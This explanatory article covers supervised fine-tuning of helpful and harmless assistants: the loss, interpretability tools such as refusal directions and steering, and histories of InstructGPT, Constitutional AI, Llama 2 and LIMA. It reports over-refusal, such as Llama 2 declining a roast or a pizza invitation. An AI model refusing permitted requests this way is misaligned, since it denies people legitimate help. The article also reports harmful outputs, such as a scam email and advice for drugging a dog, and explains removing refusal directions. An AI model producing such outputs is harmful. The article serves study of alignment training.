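# Supervised fine-tuning for helpful and harmless language models, and what it changes inside them

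## How supervised fine-tuning works and how internal change is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a language model's training on example conversations, teaching it to produce similar responses. Developers use it to turn a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with the response the model should imitate. For a general-purpose assistant, the examples usually include both useful answers to ordinary requests and responses that decline or redirect harmful ones, a mixture known as helpful and harmless data. SFT is normally the first of several training stages, and the model produced by the full sequence is called a chat model.

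SFT changes what a model writes, but researchers disagree about how much it changes the model's internal computation. This matters for safety because if SFT adds refusals to an otherwise unchanged model, they might be easy to remove.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A base model uses those probabilities to continue a document. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and stray facts about the calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant trained with SFT, preference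 training and reinforcement learning, produced Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The chat template signals that a model should answer a message rather than just continue the text. It is a fixed format that wraps every message in special marker tokens and labels it with a role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there until it emits an end marker. SFT trains the model on thousands of responses in this position, so the marker becomes a cue for assistant-like text.

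### The loss, and one step of training

Training needs a number that falls as the model gets better at imitation. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. As Lambert notes, pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference is that in SFT the sum usually skips the prompt, so the model practises answering people and not predicting what they will ask. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, found that this masking improved performance significantly.

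If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the three terms of the loss are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the total loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8) = −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

An update then raises each of the three probabilities. In a simplified example, the second position has only three candidate tokens, the demonstrated one at 0.25 and two others at 0.60 and 0.15. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The slope of this loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the demonstrated one. Training moves against the slope, so the demonstrated token's score rises by 0.75 times the step size, while the others fall by 0.60 and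 0.15 times the step size. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, which exaggerates a real update, the new probabilities are about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13.

At the first and third positions the upward push is only 0.5 and 0.2, so the push is greatest where the model gave the demonstrated token the lowest probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats this as a defect. It rewrites SFT as a form of reinforcement learning in which the implied reward grows as the token's probability shrinks, so a few improbable tokens can dominate training. It proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability.

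Real training adjusts weights, not scores, and every prompt passes through the same weights. A lesson about one prompt $x$ therefore leaks into the response to another prompt $x'$. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the leak into three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between prediction and demonstration, derived above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the weights affect the responses to the two prompts, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. If the network processes "how do I kill a Python process" much like a question about killing a person, training it to decline the question about murder will also make it more likely to decline the programming question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies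 the formula to this problem of over-refusal, but only to the first token of the response, because analyzing whole responses is much harder.

### Where SFT sits, and what imitation leaves out

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard order of training stages in 2022. In Lambert's account, it began with SFT on roughly 10,000 demonstrations. OpenAI next trained a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on human comparisons covering 33,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the scores. Tülu 3, from 2024, kept the order but changed the proportions. It used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check.

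Later recipes often alternate SFT with reinforcement learning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 started with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, SFT on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning. Several newer systems apply general SFT first, then train specialist versions with further SFT and reinforcement learning, and finally distil the specialists into a single model. Comparing a base model with a chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all this training and can't by itself isolate the effect of SFT.

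The later stages exist partly because imitation gives the model no direct signal about which responses are bad. Each SFT update lowers the probability of the alternatives to the demonstrated token, but only according to how likely they already were. If the model thought a harmless synonym and the opening of a dangerous answer were equally likely, the update lowers both equally. Over whole responses, SFT can even make bad ones more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferred and rejected replies. Both kinds of reply became more likely during training, and the rejected reply sometimes ended up with the higher probability. This was a pilot with one small model, but the cause is fairly general. SFT was teaching the model to write dialogue, and the rejected replies are also dialogue.

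*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as the special case of reward-weighted training in which every example has a reward of +1 and there are no negative examples. This makes training stable but keeps the model close to its data. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the SFT objective is also a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. On this account, an SFT model contains an implicit reward for every token. Extracting that reward and training the model further on it improved its scores on instruction-following benchmarks. Calling SFT mere copying is therefore too strong, but the implicit reward comes only from good examples and doesn't show what a failure looks like. Preference training adds that information by pairing a better response with a worse one, and reinforcement learning does so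 by scoring the model's own attempts.

### Looking inside a model

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token and each layer, the model has a vector of numbers called an activation, and every layer adds to that vector before passing it on. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers.

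Single numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that many methods instead look for directions, which are lines in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. The survey treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Researchers mostly use "feature" to mean a direction that an analysis tool links to one recognisable concept.

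An invented model with activations of just two numbers shows how the main tools work. Suppose four prompts produce these activations:

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| How to make soap | (1, 0) |
| How to make a poison gas | (4, 4) |
| How to secure my home network | (−1, 2) |
| How to break into a neighbour's network | (2, 6) |

The harmful prompts average (3, 5) and the harmless ones average (0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), the difference of means. Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation's position along that direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, so the harmful prompts are at 5.6 and 6.0 and the harmless ones at 0.6 and 1.0. When researchers find that such a direction also influences whether a chat model declines, they call it a refusal direction.

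A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activation. Here, a probe could label an input harmful if its activation's position along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is above 3, and it would classify all four inputs correctly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild an approximation $\hat{h}$. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises feature strength. In the invented model, a good dictionary would have three entries: (3, 4) for harmful requests, (1, 0) for chemistry and (−1, 2) for networks. The poison gas prompt is then harm plus chemistry, and the break-in prompt is harm plus networks.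 Three concepts fit into two numbers because no prompt uses all three at once. Many researchers suspect that real models similarly represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions, though Barez and colleagues class this as a hypothesis.

None of these tools shows that what it finds affects the model's output. To test that, researchers change an activation and observe the output. Adding (3, 4) to the activation for soap gives (4, 4), the activation for poison gas. If the invented model now refuses to explain soap, the direction influences refusal. Researchers can also do the reverse and remove the direction from the poison gas activation, which leaves (0.64, −0.48), with no component along that direction. If the model then answers the question, its refusal depended on the removed component.

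### Four levels of change

A claim that fine-tuning changed a model a lot, or hardly at all, may be about the model's outputs, weights, activations or computation. The change can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

For outputs the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the tuned model gives each possible next token $i$ the probability $P_i$ and the base model gives it $Q_i$, then

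$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when their output probabilities are identical. Suppose the base model complies with a request with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1, while the tuned model does either with probability 0.5. The divergence of the tuned model from the base is then about 0.51, and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.37, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the direction is given. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. An average KL can also mislead, because a model that behaves differently only on harmful requests will score close to zero on a test set of recipes and homework.

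*SRFT* (2025) measured a related distance between output probabilities for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical base model. SFT on reasoning examples moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning after SFT moved it part of the way back and improved its performance.

Changes in a model's weights are easy to compute but hard to interpret, because many tiny adjustments can add up to a large change in behavior. Suppose a model's choice between declining and complying depends on one score, a weighted sum of 1,152 activations that are each either 1 or −1. At a score of −3, the probability of declining is about 5 percent. Shifting every weight by 0.005, upward where the activation is 1 and downward where it is −1, adds 5.76 to the score and raises that probability to 94 percent. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically move the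 score by only about 0.17. Training produces coordinated shifts because it uses the gradient of the loss to determine which way to move each weight.

A model may need only a few trainable parameters to learn a new behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains only a correction built from two thin matrices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical case in which the correction has 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) recounts a more extreme result, in which Aghajanyan and colleagues trained only 200 parameters of RoBERTa, an older text model, and reached 90 percent of the expected performance on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. These results don't show that the change to the weights is small, because a correction with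 few parameters can still be large.

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends on the measure. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests and compared activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. At layer 22, the similarity was 0.980 for the raw activations and 0.707 for the same activations encoded as SAE features. The starting model was already an instruction-tuned chat model, so the experiment measures the effect of additional SFT, not of turning a base model into an assistant. The SAE figure is also not clearly the more accurate one. This SAE switches features on and off at thresholds, so a small shift in activations can flip a feature, and a dictionary fitted to the original model may describe the fine-tuned one less well.

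When most people ask whether training changed a model deep down, they mean its computation, or which information the later layers use and what they do with it. Reading activations does not settle this. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe trained on the internal vectors of one such network still told past from present 82.2 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50. For a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, the figure was 82.4. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a companion test on the full dataset, probes of the same type of network scored 60 percent when the network started from random word vectors and 84 percent when it started from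 pretrained ones. These were small networks of an older design, but the same caution applies to fine-tuned models, where information recovered by a probe may be left over from pretraining and play no part in the new behaviour.

Interventions give better evidence about a model's computation, but that evidence is also incomplete. If removing a direction changes nothing, a second pathway may have carried the same information, and if adding one changes behaviour, it may have done so through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

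### Three rival accounts

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the view that SFT mainly restyles outputs. On this view, a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and the demonstrations teach format, tone and the habit of answering. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a dominant perspective and cites evidence that about a thousand examples can be enough for robust alignment and that the shifts in predicted tokens fall mostly on stylistic words. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general picture, because base models can learn long chains of reasoning in later training and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. But that evidence comes from reinforcement learning, so the supervised stage could still be mostly about style.

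Another account is that SFT changes when a model uses the features it already has. The base model in the invented example might already separate poison gas from soap along (3, 4), because people treat the two differently in much of its training text. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect that direction to the words of a refusal. This would change more than style, because an existing distinction would now control whether the model refuses. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) is loosely consistent with this account. It tracked interactions, the joint effects that combinations of input words have on the output, and found that SFT on several models mostly removed noise-like interactions during a very brief early stage and rarely added reliable new ones. Training after that stage mostly added overfitted patterns.

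SFT could also create new features. In the invented model, the base would give the soap and poison gas prompts the same activation, and the direction (3, 4) would form during fine-tuning. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning a simple network can add a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining while leaving the old features intact. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. The theorem covers two-layer networks, so for language models it establishes only that SFT could create features, not how often it does.

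The accounts lead to different predictions about the base model. If SFT only changes style, a suitable prompt should elicit most of the assistant's behaviour from the base model without training. If SFT redirects existing features, a direction taken from the base model should already separate the relevant prompts, and should steer the tuned model when researchers add it there. If SFT creates features, the base model should have no counterpart to them. SFT could do all three in a single model. For example, it might change the model's tone, link refusals to a distinction the base model already represented, and create a new feature that supports a narrow skill.

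Model diffing compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find what changed inside it, and is meant to distinguish these cases directly. Its hardest problem is that the direction for a concept can rotate during training. If harm lay along (3, 4) before fine-tuning and along (4, 3) afterwards, a dictionary-based comparison may list one feature as lost and another as new. Barez and colleagues say that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that the model now represents differently. They advise treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis until further tests confirm it.

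## The first assistants trained on helpful and harmless examples

What SFT changes in a model depends on what its demonstrations contain, and developers took several years to settle on what to put in them. The usual target dates from December 2021, when researchers at Anthropic proposed calling an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest assistant gives accurate information with the right amount of uncertainty and doesn't overstate its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. The researchers chose the three words partly because they are easy to remember, and they expected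 the criteria to conflict, for example when fully helping a user would mean helping them build a bomb that could harm others.

### A prompt, and training that replaces it

Anthropic first pursued this target with a prompt instead of training. Two researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They placed these before the user's message in prompts to base models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Although none of the conversations includes a refusal, the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and they improved at picking the better of two responses in about fifty harm-related comparisons. This was early but limited evidence that base models already associate a polite, accurate assistant with declining to do harm, which fits the idea that SFT redirects existing features. The team wrote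 the comparisons itself, and they tested whether the models could recognise a good response, not whether they could write one.

A prompt of that length takes up space and computation in every conversation. Context distillation removes the need for it by training the model to behave without the prompt as it did with one. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big),$$

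where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is some other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. Suppose that at some point in a text the prompted model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "sure" 0.4, while the unprompted model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A demonstration would present one of the two words as correct. Distillation instead sets 0.6 and 0.4 as the target, and the training pressure disappears once the unprompted model matches them.

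Fine-tuning directly on the 14 conversations would have a different effect from using them as a prompt. Anthropic illustrated this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list teaches the model to count, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

To make the distillation data, the team ran text through the prompted 52-billion-parameter model and stored the 50 most probable tokens at each position. Half the text was ordinary pretraining data and half came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The only demonstrations anyone wrote were the original 14 conversations. At large enough sizes, distilled models produced about as little toxic text as prompted ones, but contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53 percent of the time.

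### InstructGPT: people write the answers

OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, selected partly for how they handled sensitive prompts. The SFT set had 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 from the contractors and 1,430 from customers. That count overstates the variety, because OpenAI often built several data points from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples. The contractors' demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens.

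Almost all of this data consisted of helpful examples. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, because it had put off the difficult design decisions that training a model to refuse would require. Only about 0.9 percent of the SFT training prompts had sensitive content. The final InstructGPT models, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to harm. The team was already considering refusals as a remedy, but warned that a model trained to refuse might "over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions".

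Human labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest and GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt higher. They preferred the SFT model, which had been fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, to both, and rated the models further trained with reinforcement learning highest. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred the full InstructGPT to the SFT model 73 percent of the time. SFT took only a little over a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

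The kind of data mattered more than the amount. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model 27 percent of the time. Most customers wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the academic collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can score.

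The safety results are harder to interpret. On a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the SFT model was the least toxic of the 175-billion-parameter models that people rated. But people also preferred it least, and its text followed least well from the prompt. OpenAI suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate responses, and a model can score well on toxicity by writing very little.

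### Constitutional AI: a model rewrites its own answers

In Anthropic's next method, the model wrote the harmless responses instead of people. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model trained only to be helpful, using reinforcement learning. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful in its response, and it replied that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advised strongly against hacking and mentioned legal trouble. The researchers used the original question and the rewritten response for training, leaving out the first draft and the criticism.

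For each round of criticism and revision, the researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random. They had 42,496 prompts from people trying to provoke harmful responses, and a base model generated another 140,335. Four revisions per prompt produced about 731,000 harmless demonstrations. To preserve helpfulness, they added two ordinary responses from the same helpful model for each of 135,296 human-written prompts. They then trained a base model on the whole mixture for a single pass.

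No one had labelled the responses as harmful or harmless, but human preferences still influenced the data indirectly, because the model that wrote every demonstration had already learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. So although the supervised stage of Constitutional AI uses the SFT loss, the behaviour it copies comes partly from reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers evaluated the SFT model by holding conversations in which two models answered each message and choosing the better response. The SFT model was both more helpful and more harmless than the base model. It was less helpful than two models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, one for helpfulness only and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more harmless than the first and less harmless than the second. A further stage of reinforcement learning, with an AI judging harmlessness,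 made the model significantly more harmless than all of these. Bai and colleagues saw the supervised stage mainly as preparation, since it gives reinforcement learning reasonable responses to start from. They dropped context distillation at this point because the gains from reinforcement learning were so much larger.

The critiques mattered less than the method's name suggests. Many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first drafts. In large models, revising without any critique worked about as well. The number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores either. Before the harmless demonstrations existed, the helpful model could apparently identify harmful content with little instruction, even though it would include that content when a user asked.

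Revision also changed how the assistant refused. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human feedback, often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The revised responses mostly discussed the subject and explained the objection. In the new comparisons, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer this style when two responses were equally harmless, so the harmlessness scores partly measure style.

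### Llama 2: a few thousand safe demonstrations

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta returned to human writers and described in much more detail how it produced the harmless half of the data. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too low in quality for dialogue. Results improved notably when they replaced millions of these examples with a smaller set from Meta's vendors. They stopped collecting at 27,540 demonstrations, still far more than the thousand used in LIMA, another 2023 experiment. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the SFT model's responses were often as good as the human ones.

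For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts that might provoke an unsafe response. Meta's instructions combined a risk category, such as crime, self-harm or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as a false premise, a misspelling or role play. The annotators then wrote the response the model should have given, which was meant to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then offer further information if possible. In one published demonstration, the user asks to be roasted brutally, with swearing. The response declines, says that hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback. This is arguably too cautious, since the user asked for the insults, and SFT would teach the model that caution too.

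Meta's model soon generalised to writing safe responses that explained why a topic was sensitive, often in more detail than the average annotator. After only a few thousand safety demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to reinforcement learning from human feedback for safety. Annotators write unevenly, and an SFT model learns to imitate their worst responses along with their best. What the best annotators can write also limits the model's quality. People are more consistent when they compare two responses, and they can recognise a response better than any they would have written.

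The early assistants' training still did not generalise to every harmful request. The second SFT version of Llama 2-Chat wrote a complete scam email asking for 10,000 dollars, while the fifth version trained with reinforcement learning refused. Too much changed between the two versions to attribute the difference to any one training stage.

Meta also used context distillation in a new way. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the model's response, and fine-tuned the model to give that response without the instruction. Unlike Anthropic's version, this is ordinary SFT on text the model wrote. The method made the model vaguer and more likely to refuse when applied to harmless prompts, so Meta used it only on hostile prompts, and only when a safety reward model scored the new response above the old one.

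### A harmful request and its harmless double

The wifi question has a harmless counterpart, asked by someone who has forgotten the password to their own network. The table shows how each recipe's rules apply to both requests. Only the Constitutional AI response to the harmful request comes from a published example.

| Training data | "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" | "Can you help me get back into my own wifi?" |
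|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 conversations, distilled | No refusal to copy, so the model has to infer one from the assistant's manner | Close to the examples, so it gets an answer |
| InstructGPT demonstrations | Probably an attempt to help, since contractors put helpfulness first | Instructions for resetting the router |
| Constitutional AI revisions | Advice against it, citing privacy and legal trouble | A direct response from the helpful model |
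| Llama 2 safety demonstrations | An explanation of the risks, then a legitimate alternative | An ordinary helpful demonstration, if the data includes such a request |

The two columns differ in the user's intent, but also in whether the prompt contains the word "hack". If nearly every training prompt with that word leads to a warning, the word predicts the warning as well as intent does, and the SFT loss doesn't favor relying on intent. Demonstrations that answer harmless requests containing "hack", such as a request for kitchen-tidying hacks, would make the loss favor intent.

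A model that relies on the word will over-refuse, like one that declines to explain how to kill a Python process. Touvron and colleagues counted a refusal as false only when it came from an irrelevant safety concern, so a model that says it can't join a video call is not over-refusing. To test how safety data affects over-refusal, they kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. They present this data as part of the reinforcement learning stage, but they trained the base model on it with the SFT recipe, so the results probably reflect SFT.

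On average, safety improved sharply and helpfulness stayed level. Individual responses changed more. In one prompt, a user preparing for a comedy roast asks for "hilariously spicy" lines. In another, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who thinks pineapple on it is an abomination, and invites her out for a slice. Touvron and colleagues published the responses with scores from 0 to 1 from their two reward models:

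| Share of the safety data used | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

At 25 percent the model objected to the roast but still supplied some milder jokes, and at 50 percent it supplied none. It went along with the pizza conversation at every step but the last, when it turned down the invitation and complained about the word "abomination". Meta picked these single responses as illustrations, so the exact turning points mean little.

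A third example shows that over-refusal can hide a lack of knowledge. Sex in a pan is a dessert, but no version of the model identified it as one. With no safety data, the model confidently described it as a spicy Thai dish. With 10 percent, it took the phrase to mean a sexual activity, and with 50 percent, it called the question inappropriate.

The average helpfulness score did not reflect any of this because few ordinary prompts look dangerous. Even with all the safety data, the model falsely refused only about 0.05 percent of prompts in the helpfulness test set. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta wrote to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Measuring over-refusal requires a test set of this kind.

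Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how few safety demonstrations are needed to make a model safer. They fine-tuned base models, including Meta's first LLaMA, on 20,000 general instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations. A few hundred demonstrations, about 3 percent of the data, made the models substantially safer without much effect on standard tests of ability. With more, the models increasingly refused safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. These models had no preference training or reinforcement learning, so SFT alone is enough to produce both the improved safety and the unnecessary refusals.

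The two experiments used similar proportions of safety data. Meta's roast response turned cautious as safety examples went from about 1 to 3 percent of the training mix, and the pizza refusal appeared at 10 percent. Bianchi and colleagues used at most about 9 percent. Meta's safety set had about fifty times as many examples, which suggests that the share of safety data matters more than the count, but two experiments with different models and tests can't establish that.

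### What open data mixes contain now

Most leading developers keep their SFT data private, so the best view of current practice comes from OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether outsiders can tell which texts a model trained on. It found that, of the open models it compared, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 gave complete access to their pretraining, mid-training and post-training data. OLMo 2's post-training consists of SFT, then DPO (a form of preference training), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

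OLMo 2 used about 0.9 million SFT examples and OLMo 3 about 2.2 million, roughly 80 times as many as Llama 2-Chat. Meta found tens of thousands to be enough, but the OLMo 2 mix has to teach mathematics, programming and many languages as well as how an assistant should behave. Language models wrote most of its responses, which makes such large numbers practical. The mix also includes WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Aya, a multilingual set of instructions.

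About 111,000 of the OLMo 2 examples, or 12 percent, come from three safety datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. That is slightly more than the share of safety data at which Llama 2 refused to go out for pizza, but the composition is different. WildJailbreak deliberately includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with responses that answer them, so training on it penalises a model for refusing just because a prompt contains a suspicious word. Anthropic's 2026 methods for Claude also add reasons and documents to the demonstrations.

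The OLMo 2 base model had seen many instructions followed by suitable responses before SFT began. Its mid-training, a late phase of text prediction on selected data, included the FLAN instruction collection and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. If researchers find assistant-like features in the base model, they can't assume that those features came from ordinary web text.

### Safety demonstrations for reasoning models

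Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives safety training more text to cover. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested several on AttaQ, a set of hostile questions. A reward model scores the responses from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1, scored 0.35, while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 0.91. Those two models had different training histories, but there was also a gap within a single model, Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. It scored 0.71 on the same category with one and 0.90 without.

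Developers have mostly responded with SFT on chains of thought that handle harmful requests safely. The results depend heavily on the model. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two models on STAR-1, a dataset of this kind, and the average AttaQ score rose by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview. Granite started out safer and had less room to improve, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the DeepSeek model ended up with the higher score.

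Jia and colleagues think the reason is that STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1, so a model trained on R1's output had already learned that style of reasoning. They found that even the less predictable tokens in STAR-1 were more probable under the DeepSeek model than under Granite. This fits their explanation, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, either of which could have affected the result.

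SafeChain and R2D-R1, two alternatives to STAR-1, did little to improve the DeepSeek model's safety and sometimes made it less safe. After training on SafeChain, for example, its safety score for explicit content fell from 0.52 to 0.49. SFT could also damage reasoning. STAR-1 largely preserved the model's results on competition mathematics but noticeably lowered its scores on graduate-level science questions, and the other two datasets did more harm.

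Jia and colleagues then trained the same DeepSeek model on STAR-1 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe responses the model generated itself. In their initial comparison, this improved safety and slightly raised accuracy on competition mathematics, whereas SFT had only kept that accuracy steady. Both methods used prompts from the same dataset, so SFT's weakness here probably came at least partly from making the model imitate someone else's reasoning.

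## LIMA: what a thousand examples can teach

Developers have fine-tuned assistants on anything from about ten thousand demonstrations to more than two million. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could do with only 1,000. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on these demonstrations, using the ordinary SFT loss. The resulting model, also called LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning, so SFT accounts for every difference between it and the base model.

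Most of the demonstrations came from the web. The researchers took 400 highly rated questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. They added 50 examples from a collection of academic language tasks and wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but uniform responses, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question. The full set contained about 750,000 tokens.

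Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's 57 percent of the time and rated LIMA's equal or better the other 43 percent. LIMA also tended to beat a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 demonstrations. This second comparison is more informative about data, because both models started from the same weights.

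Experiments on a smaller LLaMA supported the same conclusion. Training on sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the model's responses, but filtering the examples for quality raised the responses' average score by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's original data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added just 30 longer dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46.

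The evidence on harmlessness is much thinner. Only 13 of the demonstrations involved a toxic or malicious request, each paired with a partial or full refusal that included an explanation. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted something that would "look natural" to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested an allergy drug and gave guidelines for using it. With only 10 malicious prompts, the true rate of safe responses to such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Zhou and colleagues also had no comparison model trained without the 13 refusals, so it is unknown how much those refusals contributed.

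### Three claims in one hypothesis

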